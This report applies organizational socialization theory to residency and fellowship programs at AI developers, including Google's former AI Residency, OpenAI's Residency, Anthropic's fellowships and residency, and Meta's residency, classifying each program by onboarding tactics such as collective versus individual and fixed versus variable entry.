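# Residency, fellowship and cohort onboarding programs at frontier AI developers

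## What cohort programs are and how socialization tactics are classified

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, take on researchers in groups through residencies, fellowships and similar programs. They also recruit people one at a time, often from rivals, on individually negotiated terms. The names of the group programs are a rather poor guide to the actual arrangements, so this section defines a few terms by what the company provides.

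A cohort program admits several people who start together, work with mentors for a set period and are expected to produce an output. A residency is a cohort program whose participants are employees of the company and work in its research teams. OpenAI launched a six-month residency, with a first cohort in April 2022, that paid a full salary to researchers and engineers who did not yet work on AI. A safety fellowship is a cohort program that pays and mentors outside researchers to work on AI safety, usually without access to the company's internal systems. For its pilot in March 2025, Anthropic planned to match 10 to 15 fellows with its own researchers for six months without making them employees. It expected fellows in its 2026 cohorts to work mainly with open-source models and other publicly available tools.

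An individually negotiated hire is someone the company recruits alone, and whose role, pay, start date or conditions come out of a separate bargain. Think of a senior scientist who agrees to leave one lab for another in return for a personal pay package and a promised share of computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) set OpenAI's residents against this market, in which Meta was trying to poach established researchers, and described the residents' six-figure salaries as a bargain by comparison. The job advertisement OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) has a single rate of $18,300 a month, plus equity, in the place where a pay range would normally stand. (The standard wording underneath still allows base pay to vary with individual factors, so even here the terms may not be wholly common.)

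The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Anthropic planned from the start to admit any later cohorts on a rolling basis. For the round starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) mentions some flexibility in the start date and lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems alongside AI safety. Fellows who start on different dates and work on separate projects may share less than the word "cohort" suggests, and a fellow in the reinforcement learning track is not clearly in a safety fellowship.

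### Why the route in might matter

Someone who joins an AI developer to make AI safer may, after a year among its researchers, come to think that the company's approach is basically right. They may also persuade the company to do something differently. How they join could plausibly affect the balance between the two, because it affects whom they spend the first months with, who corrects their work, and whether they can compare notes with others in the same position. OpenAI reported in its Residency announcement that people hired through its earlier mentorship programs made up one in six of its technical staff. A safety fellowship may also spread a company's influence outside it, since a fellow can adopt the company's view of which problems matter and carry it to a university or another lab.

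Edgar Schein's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines organizational socialization as the process by which a new member learns a group's values, norms and required behavior. This includes learning how to do routine tasks, such as booking time on a computing cluster, and what counts as a serious risk.

The two possible results that matter most here are custodial and innovative role orientations. A newcomer with a custodial orientation accepts the role, its methods and its aims as they were handed over, while one with an innovative orientation is ready to change how the role is done or what it is for. For example, a custodial researcher who tests new models for dangerous abilities before release runs the existing tests carefully and reports the results to managers. An innovative researcher in the same job might throw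 out half the tests or argue that the testing team should be able to block a release. Neither orientation is always better. At a lab with good safety habits, a custodial newcomer helps to keep those habits, while an innovative one might want to drop them because they slow the work.

Innovation in this sense also differs from rebellion. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, draws on an earlier scheme of Schein's with three outcomes: conformity, rebellion, and "creative individualism", in which the newcomer accepts only the norms the organization cannot do without. She argues that rebels innovate little because fighting the organization takes up their energy.

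### The six dimensions

The usual vocabulary for how organizations bring people in comes from Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a 1977 working paper from MIT's business school that they published in 1979. They define socialization tactics as the ways an organization structures newcomers' early experience, and they classify these tactics along dimensions, each of which is a pair of opposites.

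Collective entry takes newcomers through the same experiences together, while individual entry takes them one at a time, like apprentices. Ten residents who start on the same day and attend the same month of seminars enter collectively, while a scientist who joins a team alone enters individually. Collective entry is expected to make newcomers conform, though Epstein mentions that a group trained apart from the regular staff can develop its own solidarity and push back.

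Newcomers learn apart from regular staff in formal entry and on the job in informal entry. OpenAI moved towards informal entry when it replaced its Scholars and Fellows programs, which relied on a curriculum, with a Residency in which residents worked on active projects alongside its teams.

In sequential entry, the newcomer follows a known series of stages to the target role, while in random entry the stages are unclear or keep changing. The opening of Anthropic's pilot was sequential, with project selection and mentor matching before the research. An engineer who moves between teams as needs arise, when nobody can say which moves lead to a research post, is at the random end of the scale.

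Newcomers know the timetable under fixed entry but not under variable entry. A six-month residency is fixed, while a permanent job in which the manager will hand over a project "when you're ready" is variable. One placement can contain both, which matters particularly for temporary programs. OpenAI described its 2022 Residency as a pathway to a full-time role but gave no date for deciding who would get one. The end of the placement was therefore fixed, but the timing of conversion (the move to a permanent job at the same company) was left open.

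A newcomer's entry is serial if they have a predecessor or role model who does the same kind of work, and disjunctive if they have nobody to follow. Mentoring is the clearest sign of serial entry. For example, OpenAI places residents under senior researchers and engineers, according to its more recent listing. The first person a lab hires to study whether AI systems have welfare would have a disjunctive entry, even with friendly colleagues.

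Investiture affirms the identity and skills a newcomer brings, while divestiture strips them away so that the organization can replace them. OpenAI's Residency asked research applicants for a record of achievement in another field, such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience, which suggests investiture. A lab would be practicing divestiture if it told a physicist to disregard their training and allowed them no experiments until they had cleaned data for three months.

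Epstein lists a seventh pair, tournament or contest, which concerns whether a single early failure ends a person's chances of advancement. Gareth Jones's *Socialization Tactics, Self-Efficacy, and Newcomers' Adjustments to Organizations* (1986), which shaped much of the later research, used the six pairs above. Leaving out the seventh matters little here, although a residency that ends in one yes-or-no decision about a job somewhat resembles a tournament.

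Jones also named the two ends of the scale. Institutionalized tactics are collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture, and together they give newcomers a common, planned entry. Individualized tactics are the six opposites, and they give one person an unstructured entry. Cohort programs and negotiated hires can each mix the two. A resident can start with a group and then learn everything informally inside one team, and a senior hire can arrive alone with a fixed timetable and a very warm welcome.

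### Where the predictions conflict

Jones expected institutionalized tactics to produce custodial orientations and individualized tactics to produce innovative ones on all six dimensions. Van Maanen and Schein had predicted the reverse on two of them. The table gives Van Maanen and Schein's predictions as Epstein restates them, with "non-innovative" in place of "custodial".

| Dimension | Van Maanen and Schein, as restated by Epstein | Jones |
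|---|---|---|
| Collective / individual | Collective: custodial. Individual: either, depending on who trains the newcomer | Collective: custodial. Individual: innovative |
| Formal / informal | Formal: custodial. Informal: either, depending on who trains the newcomer | Formal: custodial. Informal: innovative |
| Sequential / random | Sequential: custodial. Random: innovative | Sequential: custodial. Random: innovative |
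| Fixed / variable | Fixed: innovative in her text, "either" in her summary table. Variable: custodial | Fixed: custodial. Variable: innovative |
| Serial / disjunctive | Serial: custodial. Disjunctive: innovative | Serial: custodial. Disjunctive: innovative |
| Investiture / divestiture | Investiture: innovative. Divestiture: custodial | Investiture: custodial. Divestiture: innovative |

The argument for the older prediction about timetables is that newcomers who do not know when the next step will come grow anxious, and the people who can promote them or hold them back gain power over them, so conforming is the safe response. A fixed timetable removes that anxiety and leaves newcomers freer to try things.

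This reasoning has a problem, at least in Epstein's version. She proposes that moderate anxiety goes with innovation, and that very high anxiety or none goes with its absence. She calls formal entry custodial because clear instructions leave the newcomer with little to be anxious about. But she also holds that anxiety is unlikely under a fixed timetable, so by the same rule a fixed timetable should be custodial too. Jones reaches that conclusion from the general idea that a settled, clearly laid out entry encourages newcomers to take the role as given.

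Jones disagrees with Van Maanen and Schein about how newcomers respond to investiture, which means being accepted as they are. Suppose a lab hires someone partly because of their worries about AI, and tells them so. Van Maanen and Schein would expect this person to keep the worries and act on them, since nobody has asked them to become someone else. Jones would expect the same welcome to make the newcomer comfortable, which gives them less reason to change the lab. Both accounts seem believable for an AI developer, and they may well both be true of different people.

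Epstein tested the theory by interviewing 13 supervisors in the engineering organization of a computer firm that she had chosen because it was innovative. The firm's practices matched the theory on six of the seven dimensions, including investiture, but it had no fixed timetables even though it was innovative. She attributed this to fast growth and fast-moving technology, conditions under which the lack of a timetable need not frighten anyone. AI developers share those conditions, so her result is some evidence about them, but it is limited because she took the firm's innovativeness as given and did not measure newcomers' orientation.

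The two accounts make different predictions about a residency that is collective, fixed and serial and that practices investiture. Jones would expect all four tactics to produce custodial newcomers, while Van Maanen and Schein would expect two to do so and two to have the opposite effect. Even a complete list of a program's tactics therefore can't establish which orientation its participants end up with. That requires separate evidence of what they went on to think and do.

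### The rule for marking a dimension

This report classifies a program or a hire on a dimension only where a document or a first-person account shows the practice. Otherwise, it marks that dimension "unknown". If the evidence covers only one phase, such as the first two weeks, the classification applies only to that phase.

This is stricter than Epstein's practice. She classified her interview material by inference and treated a view as supported when no supervisor contradicted it. That may be reasonable for hour-long recorded interviews, but it is a poor idea for recruitment pages, which companies write to attract applicants and which leave out most of what happens day to day. Epstein also notes that her supervisors described the practices they espoused, and that finding out what they actually did would have required hearing from newcomers as well. Program documents are likewise statements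 of intent. A promised mentor is evidence of a serial design, but only participants can report whether they received the mentoring.

### Three explanations of shared views

Suppose ten people enter a program and, a year later, everyone from the group who still works at the company thinks its approach to safety is sound. The company may have admitted only people who already thought so. Four of the ten may have arrived with doubts and changed their minds while working there, which is socialization. Or four doubters may have left, leaving the six who agreed from the beginning. An outsider who polled the staff at the end of the year would get the same answer in all three cases. In the first and third cases nobody changed their mind, and both are called selection effects.

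Selection alone can strongly shape a workforce. The supervisors Epstein interviewed looked for individualistic, creative recruits, and she attributes the similarity among the firm's people to this search for fit. If the workforce was innovative, the way the firm treated newcomers after they arrived may have had little to do with it. AI developers also select partly for outlook. Anthropic's criteria for its pilot included a genuine commitment to, or interest in, safe and beneficial AI.

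Anticipatory socialization, which means taking on a group's views and habits before joining it, makes selection and socialization harder to separate. Epstein dates the start of socialization to the first contact with the organization, often a recruiting interview. For an AI lab it could begin earlier, when an applicant spends months reading the company's papers and shapes a research proposal to suit them. The company may have changed that applicant's mind a good deal, but a survey on the first day of the program would record them as someone who already agreed. People also revise their views for reasons no employer controls, such as a new model doing something they had thought was years away, so a change of mind during a program is not necessarily caused by the program.

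Departures are the hardest of these to find in public material, because companies mostly quote the people who stayed. OpenAI's Residency announcement includes testimonials from three participants in its earlier programs. Two worked at OpenAI at the time, and the third was about to return as a full-time researcher on its alignment team.

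## Google's residency, from its documents and one resident's account

Google's residency is a good program to try all six dimensions on, because the company published a fair amount about how it worked and Joe Antognini, a resident in the second cohort, wrote a long account of his time there. The program has ended. Its last open call seems to have been in November 2019, for a cohort starting in 2020, and Google's AI teams now take on junior researchers in other ways.

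### From one team to nine locations

The residency began in Google Brain, the company's research team for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's language models). Google launched it in October 2015 as a 12-month program for people who wanted to start a career in the field, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. Dean and Phillips (2017), in *Google Brain Residency Program*, wrote that some residents were new graduates, with degrees ranging from a bachelor's to a doctorate, while others had worked in industry for years. Their subjects included computer science, physics, biology and neuroscience. According to Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program*, a page for applicants to the 2018 intake, the program was meant to train the next generation of deep learning researchers, since people in many fields wanted to use the method and too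 few had hands-on experience.

The first class had 27 people. The second had 35, according to *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), written by two alumni of the first. For the 2018 intake, Google dropped "Brain" from the name and let residents choose between the Brain team, a machine perception team and its AI group in New York. Lee (2018), who managed the program, described the 2018 class as the first to join teams across Google's offices worldwide. *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reported nearly 100 residents in nine locations by the following autumn. An even split would have put about eleven in each location, so a resident in 2019 may have had fewer fellow residents nearby than one in 2016, even though the program was almost four times as large.

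The residency's end date is less clear. Meckley invited applications for a fifth cohort and announced that residents in the next cycle could extend their stay to 18 months. In June 2021 Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Google still had an 18-month program for AI researchers and had no updates on it. Google Research's staff profile *Jacob Austin* describes an AI Resident on the Brain team who worked on getting large language models to write programs, but it is undated. Google Research's list of posts about its programs has no residency announcement between October 2020 and December 2023.

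In April 2023 Google combined the Brain team with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, under Demis Hassabis (Alba and Love, 2023). Google may have dropped the residency then, since the program had grown out of Brain, but this is a guess, and Google may have stopped admitting residents a year or more earlier.

No current program directly replaces the residency. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* is a paid internship of 12 to 24 weeks in which each student works in person with a host team. It is open only to people enrolled in a degree, which rules out many of the industry recruits and PhD graduates the residency used to take. Google DeepMind's *Post-Doctoral Researcher, PhD, 2026 Start, DeepMind (Fixed-Term Contract)* (2026) describes a job in Bengaluru that is closer to the residency in length, lasting 12 to 24 months, and comes with research mentors. Google DeepMind has also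 advertised a 24-month role in India for people who have not yet decided whether to do a doctorate. Like the residency, both jobs give junior researchers a long, fixed-term placement, but the advertisements don't mention a common start date or a shared orientation, so it is unclear whether the people hired form a cohort.

### The first month

Antognini began with two days of general orientation for new Google employees, followed by about three weeks of orientation for residents. During this period he had an orientation mentor, took a course in deep learning and did a mini-project. He found the quality of the mentoring arrangement uneven. More than a hundred project pitches followed, after which residents were free to choose what to work on.

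Google described a similar plan to applicants for the 2018 intake. Residents would spend two weeks in company orientation sessions mixed with introductory deep learning classes, then do a short project within a week while they arranged their longer projects and mentors. Both versions take about three weeks. The main difference is that Antognini, who was in the 2017 class, separates the company's general orientation from the residents' own, while Google's description combines them. Both could be accurate, since they cover different years.

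The course may not have existed from the beginning. Raffel, who was in the first cohort, said that for a beginner the residency was like the first year of a PhD without the classes. Google also compared the program to graduate school when describing it to applicants, but by then it was promising classes too. Antognini puts his cohort at about 30 people, while Metz and Liu counted 35. Perhaps a few people started late or he was rounding, but the difference doesn't affect the classification.

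Researchers pitched over a hundred projects to 30 to 35 residents, or about three for each resident. This put residents in a fairly strong position, and a researcher with a dull project could easily have ended up with nobody to work on it. Google told applicants that they could propose their own ideas as well as pick from a list, that they could have several mentors at once, and that mentors would change as projects did. The applicant page also quotes residents who seem to have been in Antognini's cohort. Ishaan Gulrajani wrote that he had the autonomy to work on the problems he thought most important, and Sam Smith that he had complete control over his research. Google naturally picked residents who were happy with the program, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. Their descriptions of choosing their own work are more useful, because Antognini, who was writing for himself, reports the same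 freedom.

Antognini's report that he took a deep learning course is enough to establish that there was one. He can also report that the mentoring seemed uneven to him, but not what share of residents had a bad mentor. He can't speak for the 2018 and 2019 cohorts, which Google spread over many more teams and offices. His description of his first month also can't establish whether it changed anyone's opinions.

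### Leaving officially, staying unofficially

Officially, residents left at the end of the program. Antognini writes that, unofficially, most were expected to stay at Google, but the real requirements for staying were unclear.

Google's public statements fit the unofficial version better. In their post on Google's blog, published the week the second cohort arrived, Metz and Liu wrote that many members of the first were staying on the Brain team as full-time employees, although the formal terms had everyone leaving after a year. Google's page for applicants to the 2018 intake covers eligibility, visas, classes and mentors, but doesn't explain how a resident gets a permanent job or who decides.

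The program therefore counts as fixed in its term, which has an end date, and variable in the passage to permanent status, which has neither a date nor a known condition that would let a resident work one out. A resident in her seventh month with one paper accepted and a second project going badly would know when her placement ends, but not whether one paper is enough for a permanent job, whether her mentor's opinion counts for more than the paper, or whether somebody has already made the decision.

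The residency is a milder case of variable entry because its fixed term limits the wait for a job offer. In a permanent job, a promotion might come next year or in five years, whereas a resident finds out within twelve months. But a year is long enough for the uncertainty to matter, particularly for anyone whose fallback was a doctorate. American PhD programs mostly take applications around December, so a resident who started in July would have had to prepare an application before the placement was half over.

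Residents who can't see how hiring decisions are made may worry about getting a permanent job even if most of them get one. There is some evidence for this from another Google program, the Engineering Residency, which gave entry-level software engineers a year on different teams and a chance at a permanent job. According to an employees' presentation that Reuters saw, nearly all of those residents became regular employees, yet concern about getting an offer still made the program feel "probationary". Google replaced it with a scheme that, the company said, would provide permanent employment. The comparison is imperfect, because the presentation was part of a campaign against unequal pay and machine learning researchers may have had better offers elsewhere.

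### The six dimensions

The table covers the second cohort and splits the year at the point when residents had chosen their projects, because the classification changes then. The last row starts with "unknown" because the evidence on that dimension is about recruitment and project choice, not how staff treated people during orientation.

| Dimension | First month | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
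| Collective / individual | Collective | Mostly individual |
| Formal / informal | Formal | Informal |
| Sequential / random | Sequential | Random |
| Fixed / variable | Fixed | End date fixed, conversion variable |
| Serial / disjunctive | Serial | Serial |
| Investiture / divestiture | Unknown | Investiture, on limited evidence |

**Collective or individual.** The residency seems to have been mostly individual. Entry was clearly collective for the second class, though, which arrived in the same week and went through a common orientation. After the pitches, each resident had their own projects and mentors. Still, Kathryn Rough, another of the residents on Google's page, wrote about being surrounded by a cohort of residents, and several of the papers that Dean and Phillips listed for the first class have two residents among their authors.

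Most of the training in Google's residency was informal. The course and orientation, which residents spent apart from the research teams, took two days plus three weeks, or roughly a fifteenth of the year. After that, residents learned by working with researchers.

**Sequential or random.** Orientation had a set order, from classes to a short project to the choice of a longer one. The later months had no set order. Google told residents to expect a mix of short and long projects and changing mentors, and Antognini found the requirements for a permanent job unclear. The program was therefore sequential if the target role was "resident with a project", which residents reached within weeks, but random if it was "permanent researcher at Google", because nobody had published the stages that led there.

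**Fixed or variable.** Google gave lengths for the program and for the parts of the orientation, so the first month was fixed. The later cohorts need a different entry from the one in the table because Google allowed extensions to 18 months, so residents could no longer be sure at the start when they would finish. Meckley didn't explain who would grant an extension or on what grounds.

**Serial or disjunctive.** Residents' entry was serial because their mentors already did the kind of work they were learning to do. The second cohort also had former residents to learn from, since members of the first had stayed on the Brain team and could describe what the year was like. The first cohort had only researchers. Antognini complained about orientation mentors, but his entry still counts as serial because the label requires only that newcomers have guides, however poor. Readers can therefore infer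 little from it about the help a newcomer actually got.

**Investiture or divestiture.** In a recruiting flyer for the 2018 intake, Google (2017) invited people with research experience in subjects such as physics or bioinformatics who wanted to apply machine learning to those subjects. Rough had a doctorate in epidemiology and had researched the safety of prescription drugs, and as a resident she worked on deep learning for health and medicine. This is good evidence that Google valued her existing expertise. Smith had a doctorate in theoretical physics and worked on stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. His training may have been very useful there, or he may have had to start again; a short testimonial isn't enough to tell which. Free choice of project points towards investiture, but choosing one's work is a little different from having one's existing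 identity affirmed.

### What the two theories predict for it

All five dimensions with evidence for the first month fall at the institutionalized end, so Jones would expect that month to push residents towards a custodial orientation. For the rest of the year, he would expect individual, informal and random entry and the uncertainty about conversion to make residents more innovative, and the fixed term, mentors and investiture to make them less so. Because the institutionalized month is so short, Google's program doesn't closely match the common picture of a residency as a way to shape newcomers to a standard.

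Van Maanen and Schein predict a much larger role for mentors, because when newcomers are trained individually and informally, the effect depends on who trains them. Nearly eleven months of Google's program were informal and mostly individual. Two residents who took the same deep learning course could therefore have ended up with quite different views if one spent the year with a mentor who defended the team's habits and the other with a mentor who questioned them. On this theory, uneven mentoring would be one of the main causes of what residents ended up thinking. The uncertain route to a permanent job should also add some pressure to conform, especially if mentors had a say in the decision, which is unclear from Google's documents.

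Counting original papers would be a poor test of any of this, because Google hired residents to do new research. A resident who invented a better training method was doing the job as Google defined it, and could have had a fully custodial view of it. A resident who argued that the team should stop publishing some kinds of result would be better evidence of an innovative orientation. One item on Meckley's list of residents' achievements beyond publishing comes closer to that, the founding of Queer in AI, an organization for queer researchers in the field. This was not part of the role as Google described it, although it may have changed the research community outside the company more than it changed residents' work inside it.

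## Residencies and fixed-term placements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI was still advertising its Residency in December 2025, six years after Google's last known open call for residents. Both companies sought mostly scientists and engineers from outside AI, but OpenAI gave its residents less choice over their work and eventually stopped having them start together. Anthropic has recently sought established experts and pays them much more.

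### OpenAI's move from a curriculum to team projects

Before 2022 OpenAI ran two programs for newcomers to AI research, Scholars and Fellows. Jacqueline Hehir, who ran the Residency that followed, explained the difference at an information session for applicants in August 2024, which OpenAI (2025) later put online with a transcript. She said that Fellows came from neighboring sciences, while Scholars were working towards a PhD or another higher degree. According to Hehir, OpenAI merged the programs because it wanted people from both groups. The division was probably less tidy, since two of the three alumni in OpenAI's announcement of the Residency had been both Scholars and Fellows, and one of them had prepared for a year with online courses. For some people the two programs may have been successive stages on the way to a job.

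The merger replaced the curriculum with work on active projects. A neuroscientist learning to train a language model, for example, would learn whatever her project needed that month instead of doing exercises in an order chosen for teaching. She would learn from colleagues who were waiting for the result, so her mistakes could take up their time as well as her own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, wanted to teach the most important practical skills "in a hands-on way as quickly as possible".

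The change made entry more informal and probably less collective. People on the same curriculum work on the same problems in the same week and can compare notes, which is harder for residents on separate teams. Research also tends to be less predictable than a curriculum with known stages, but OpenAI restored some structure. As Hehir described it, a resident began with a small project, moved on to a main project, and gave presentations at the halfway point and the end. Resident and mentor worked closely for the first 60 to 90 days, a third to a half of the placement. The mentor coached the resident and did not assign daily tasks.

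OpenAI's first residents started together in April 2022. By the time of its information session, the company had dropped cohorts because fixed start dates ruled out some candidates and didn't suit research teams whose needs changed quickly. Residents could now start at any time from January to October. OpenAI expected to take a little over 30 in 2024, with 10 to 20 present at any moment. Hart Andrin, who came from hedge funds in 2023 and started with a cohort, counted some of its members among his closest friends in the city. A resident who starts alone can still meet a dozen others, but perhaps nobody at the same point in the placement.

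The Residency no longer fully meets the definition of a cohort program because its residents don't start together. It is now somewhere between a cohort program and an ordinary fixed-term job with a mentor and an alumni network.

### Whom OpenAI selected, and for which team

Hehir said that OpenAI wanted to "stave off an echo chamber" of people with a standard training in machine learning, so it set no degree requirement. It held applicants to as high a technical bar as permanent staff but tested them mainly on mathematics and programming. It gave them separate interviews because the regular ones would have favored people who already knew machine learning. Successful applicants included professional poker players, whom Hehir valued for their statistics and intuition.

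The echo chamber in this sense concerns training, and people with different training can still agree about much else. Ten residents from ten sciences could all believe that OpenAI is right to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). Hehir advised applicants to read about the company's mission and vision, because many of the behavioral interviews would come back to them. Most employers ask something like this, so it may not be a severe filter. Still, someone who thinks nobody should build such a system would presumably either not apply or have an awkward interview. The selection process could easily have widened the range of disciplines at OpenAI while leaving the range of opinions about its purpose as narrow as before.

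Google's second cohort heard over a hundred pitches before choosing projects. At OpenAI, Hehir worked with each candidate before they arrived to match them to a team, based on their skills, their interests and which teams had room. Candidates had little say in the decision because most of the research was confidential, and they got only limited information even under a nondisclosure agreement. Andrin was content with this, and said he couldn't have picked between teams beforehand because he didn't know what any of them did.

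The match also determines who trains the resident, which according to Van Maanen and Schein matters a lot when entry is individual and informal. By 2024 many former residents had become mentors, and some were managers. They know what it is like to arrive without a background in AI, which must reassure a resident from another field whose first experiment has failed. But they learned most of what they know about AI research at OpenAI, so they may have few other approaches to teach.

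### The terms for staying at OpenAI

OpenAI has become more guarded in describing the route to a permanent job. In an undated listing with a salary of $17,500 a month, it expected residents to "ramp up" over six months into full-time contributors. That salary equals the $210,000 a year that Hehir quoted in 2024, so the listing is probably from around then. At the information session, she said that OpenAI ideally wanted residents to stay and that a very high share did. She said it did not aim to keep everyone, because it took calculated risks in choosing residents. She also said that residents were not competing with each other, because OpenAI did not put several on one team and make a single offer.

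In its Residency 2026 listing, OpenAI calls the program a "talent discovery engine" and says some residents may be considered for full-time roles, depending on performance and business needs. It also says residents should be open to a permanent role. Employment is at-will, which means the company can end it at any time.

A program for discovering talent expects some residents not to get jobs, whereas in a training program that outcome disappoints everyone involved. The new wording may not signal such a shift, since a cautious lawyer could have written it and the share of residents who stay may not have changed. But it gives a resident in 2026 less assurance of a job than one had in 2024, and residents can't control "business needs".

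The timing is clearer than it was in 2022, because the 2026 listing places the decision at the end of the program. For some residents, the decision affects immigration as well as salary. OpenAI helped foreign residents with work authorization, but Hehir said that it would not start the process for a green card (permanent residence in the United States) until they converted. These residents therefore have a fairly strong reason not to annoy anyone whose opinion might affect the decision.

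### Anthropic's fellowships for scientists and scholars

Anthropic uses short placements to have outside experts improve Claude, its AI model, in their own subjects. It ran a pilot for scientists and engineers, in person in San Francisco, from June 15 to September 15, 2026. In its listing, Anthropic offered about $3,800 a week, a mentor, access to internal evaluation tools and a project suited to each fellow's background. As an example, Anthropic described a materials scientist who finds that Claude reasons badly about phase stability and builds a set of property prediction tasks to address the gap. More than 20 fellows took part, according to Business Today, and Anthropic says the datasets and evaluations they made now inform Claude's training and the company's internal science tests.

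For 2027 Anthropic planned two fellowships, both from January 12 to May 8. The STEM Fellowship continues the pilot. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes the other, which is for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for the term, or roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week, well above the pilot's rate. The pilot was open to people still finishing a PhD, but NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that STEM applicants for 2027 need a PhD and several years of experience, such as postdoctoral or faculty work. Conceptual Reasoning applicants can still be finishing a PhD.

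Anthropic's conceptual fellows don't fit neatly into the usual categories. They have fixed-term contracts with an employer of record, an outside firm that is their legal employer while they work with Anthropic, so they are not quite residents. Their job is to make Claude reason better about their field, and they can use internal tools, which sets them apart from fellows in a safety fellowship like the Anthropic Fellows Program. Some fellowships may be extended, but the listing mentions no route to a permanent post.

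All fellows must attend a one-week orientation in San Francisco. According to Business Today, the STEM Fellows then work in small pods by subject and collaborate with Anthropic researchers weekly. If that means one meeting a week, the chemists in a pod would work mostly with each other and could well keep their own idea of what a good chemistry test looks like. They would have less independence if the researchers were around all week. Anthropic says that fellows work alongside its research teams, which suggests closer contact but is too general to confirm it.

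A philosopher in the fellowship program might write hard ethical cases and a way to score the answers, then turn them into a reinforcement learning environment, a set of tasks on which a model is trained to score well. That philosopher could change how Claude reasons about ethics for millions of users without questioning the role Anthropic gave them. Socialization researchers would call this acceptance of the role a custodial orientation, even though the philosopher might affect the product more than many innovative employees do.

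### The Anthropic Residency

Anthropic has used the word "residency" for two rather different programs. The older one, described in Anthropic's undated listing *Resident*, lasted 6 to 12 months and was for people in other fields who wanted to become machine learning researchers. Applicants already needed to understand the basics of deep learning, and a record of published research or software engineering elsewhere was an advantage.

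In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a residency aimed at "established technical leaders", such as professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. Pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job board's automatic summary of the listing, gives pay for the London version as £265,000 to £375,000 a year. It lists the hiring steps as a recruiter screen, a technical assessment, a research discussion and a reference check.

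Residents don't need a background in machine learning. They get time for self-study, talks, a computing budget and regular one-on-one meetings with a mentor. Potential mentors include Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who lead Anthropic's Alignment Science and Alignment Stress-Testing teams. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to go on to full-time AI research, there or elsewhere.

Anthropic is recruiting senior people because it believes that, as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. A professor of fluid dynamics who has run a laboratory for twenty years would be recruited for her judgment about which problems matter, but would begin by taking a problem from someone else's list. That may be the quickest way to learn an unfamiliar field,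 but she would learn Anthropic's view of which problems are important before forming her own, and six weeks is probably too short to form one.

The arrangement resembles an individually negotiated hire in some ways, because applicants state how long they would like to stay and Anthropic tries to be flexible about start dates. Only the three lengths and the pay range are standard.

### Meta's residency

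Meta's AI residency lasted a year and took mostly recent graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree. Meta AI (2022) introduced 14 residents from the 2021–2022 cohort, in London, New York, Seattle and Menlo Park. Meta recommended the program to people who wanted more preparation before graduate school, and ten of the 14 were about to start a PhD or hoped to apply for one. One was joining a biotech company, and Meta did not report that any would stay. Meta invited applications for a 2023 cohort, but it is unclear whether the program has continued since.

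### The six dimensions

The table omits OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows programs and Anthropic's older residency. The OpenAI programs count as formal because they had a curriculum, but the evidence covers little else about them. The listing for Anthropic's residency shows only that residents had mentors and a term of 6 to 12 months.

| Dimension | OpenAI Residency | Anthropic's 2027 fellowships | Anthropic Residency, 2026 | Meta AI residency |
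|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective / individual | Collective start at first, individual by 2024 | Collective | Individual | Unknown |
| Formal / informal | Informal | Formal for one week, then mostly informal | Mostly informal, with self-study and talks | Informal |
| Sequential / random | Sequential within the placement | Unknown after orientation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fixed / variable | Fixed term; date of the job decision unclear in 2022, at the end in 2026 | Fixed, with possible extensions | Fixed once the resident and Anthropic agree on a length | Fixed |
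| Serial / disjunctive | Serial | Serial for STEM, partly disjunctive for Conceptual Reasoning | Serial | Serial |
| Investiture / divestiture | Investiture of skills, some divestiture of the old career | Investiture | Investiture, except in the choice of problem | Unknown |

Meta called its residents a cohort, but they were spread across four cities, and Meta didn't describe any shared training. The program counts as informal because residents learned by doing a researcher's daily work.

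The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship's entry is mixed because a mentor who trains models is not necessarily a role model for a legal scholar. A STEM Fellow can see the work of more than 20 predecessors, while the first philosophers and economists will have mentors but no predecessors in their exact job. Van Maanen and Schein would expect this to give these fellows more freedom to define the job, but the scoped projects limit that freedom because Anthropic will have already defined part of it.

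Jones would predict that OpenAI's move away from cohorts made residents somewhat more innovative. Van Maanen and Schein would not predict this without knowing more about the mentors. If most mentors are former residents who like how OpenAI does research, a resident who works alone with one of them could easily become more custodial than residents in a cohort would have.

### Beginners and experts

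A program can use people's existing skills while moving them out of their old field. OpenAI wanted its residents' mathematics, programming and research instincts, and Hehir told applicants that she preferred to build on the skills they had. But OpenAI did not want residents to continue in their old subject. Hehir described the Residency as a transition from one role to another, and anyone with an academic post had to take formal leave from it. A physicist who joined would still use her methods but would stop working on physics for at least six months. Meta's program took recent graduates, who mostly had less established careers to leave.

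A physicist in Anthropic's STEM Fellowship would keep doing physics, since she was chosen for her knowledge of it, and she could return to her department in May. The Anthropic Residency falls between these cases. A professor of fluid dynamics who joins it gives up her subject, but her experience of leading research is supposed to remain useful.

A company can affirm a newcomer's skills without welcoming their opinions. OpenAI could admire a poker player's feel for probability and not care what he thinks about releasing powerful models. The predictions about investiture concern the newcomer's whole identity, so a listing that praises unusual backgrounds is fairly weak evidence for either one.

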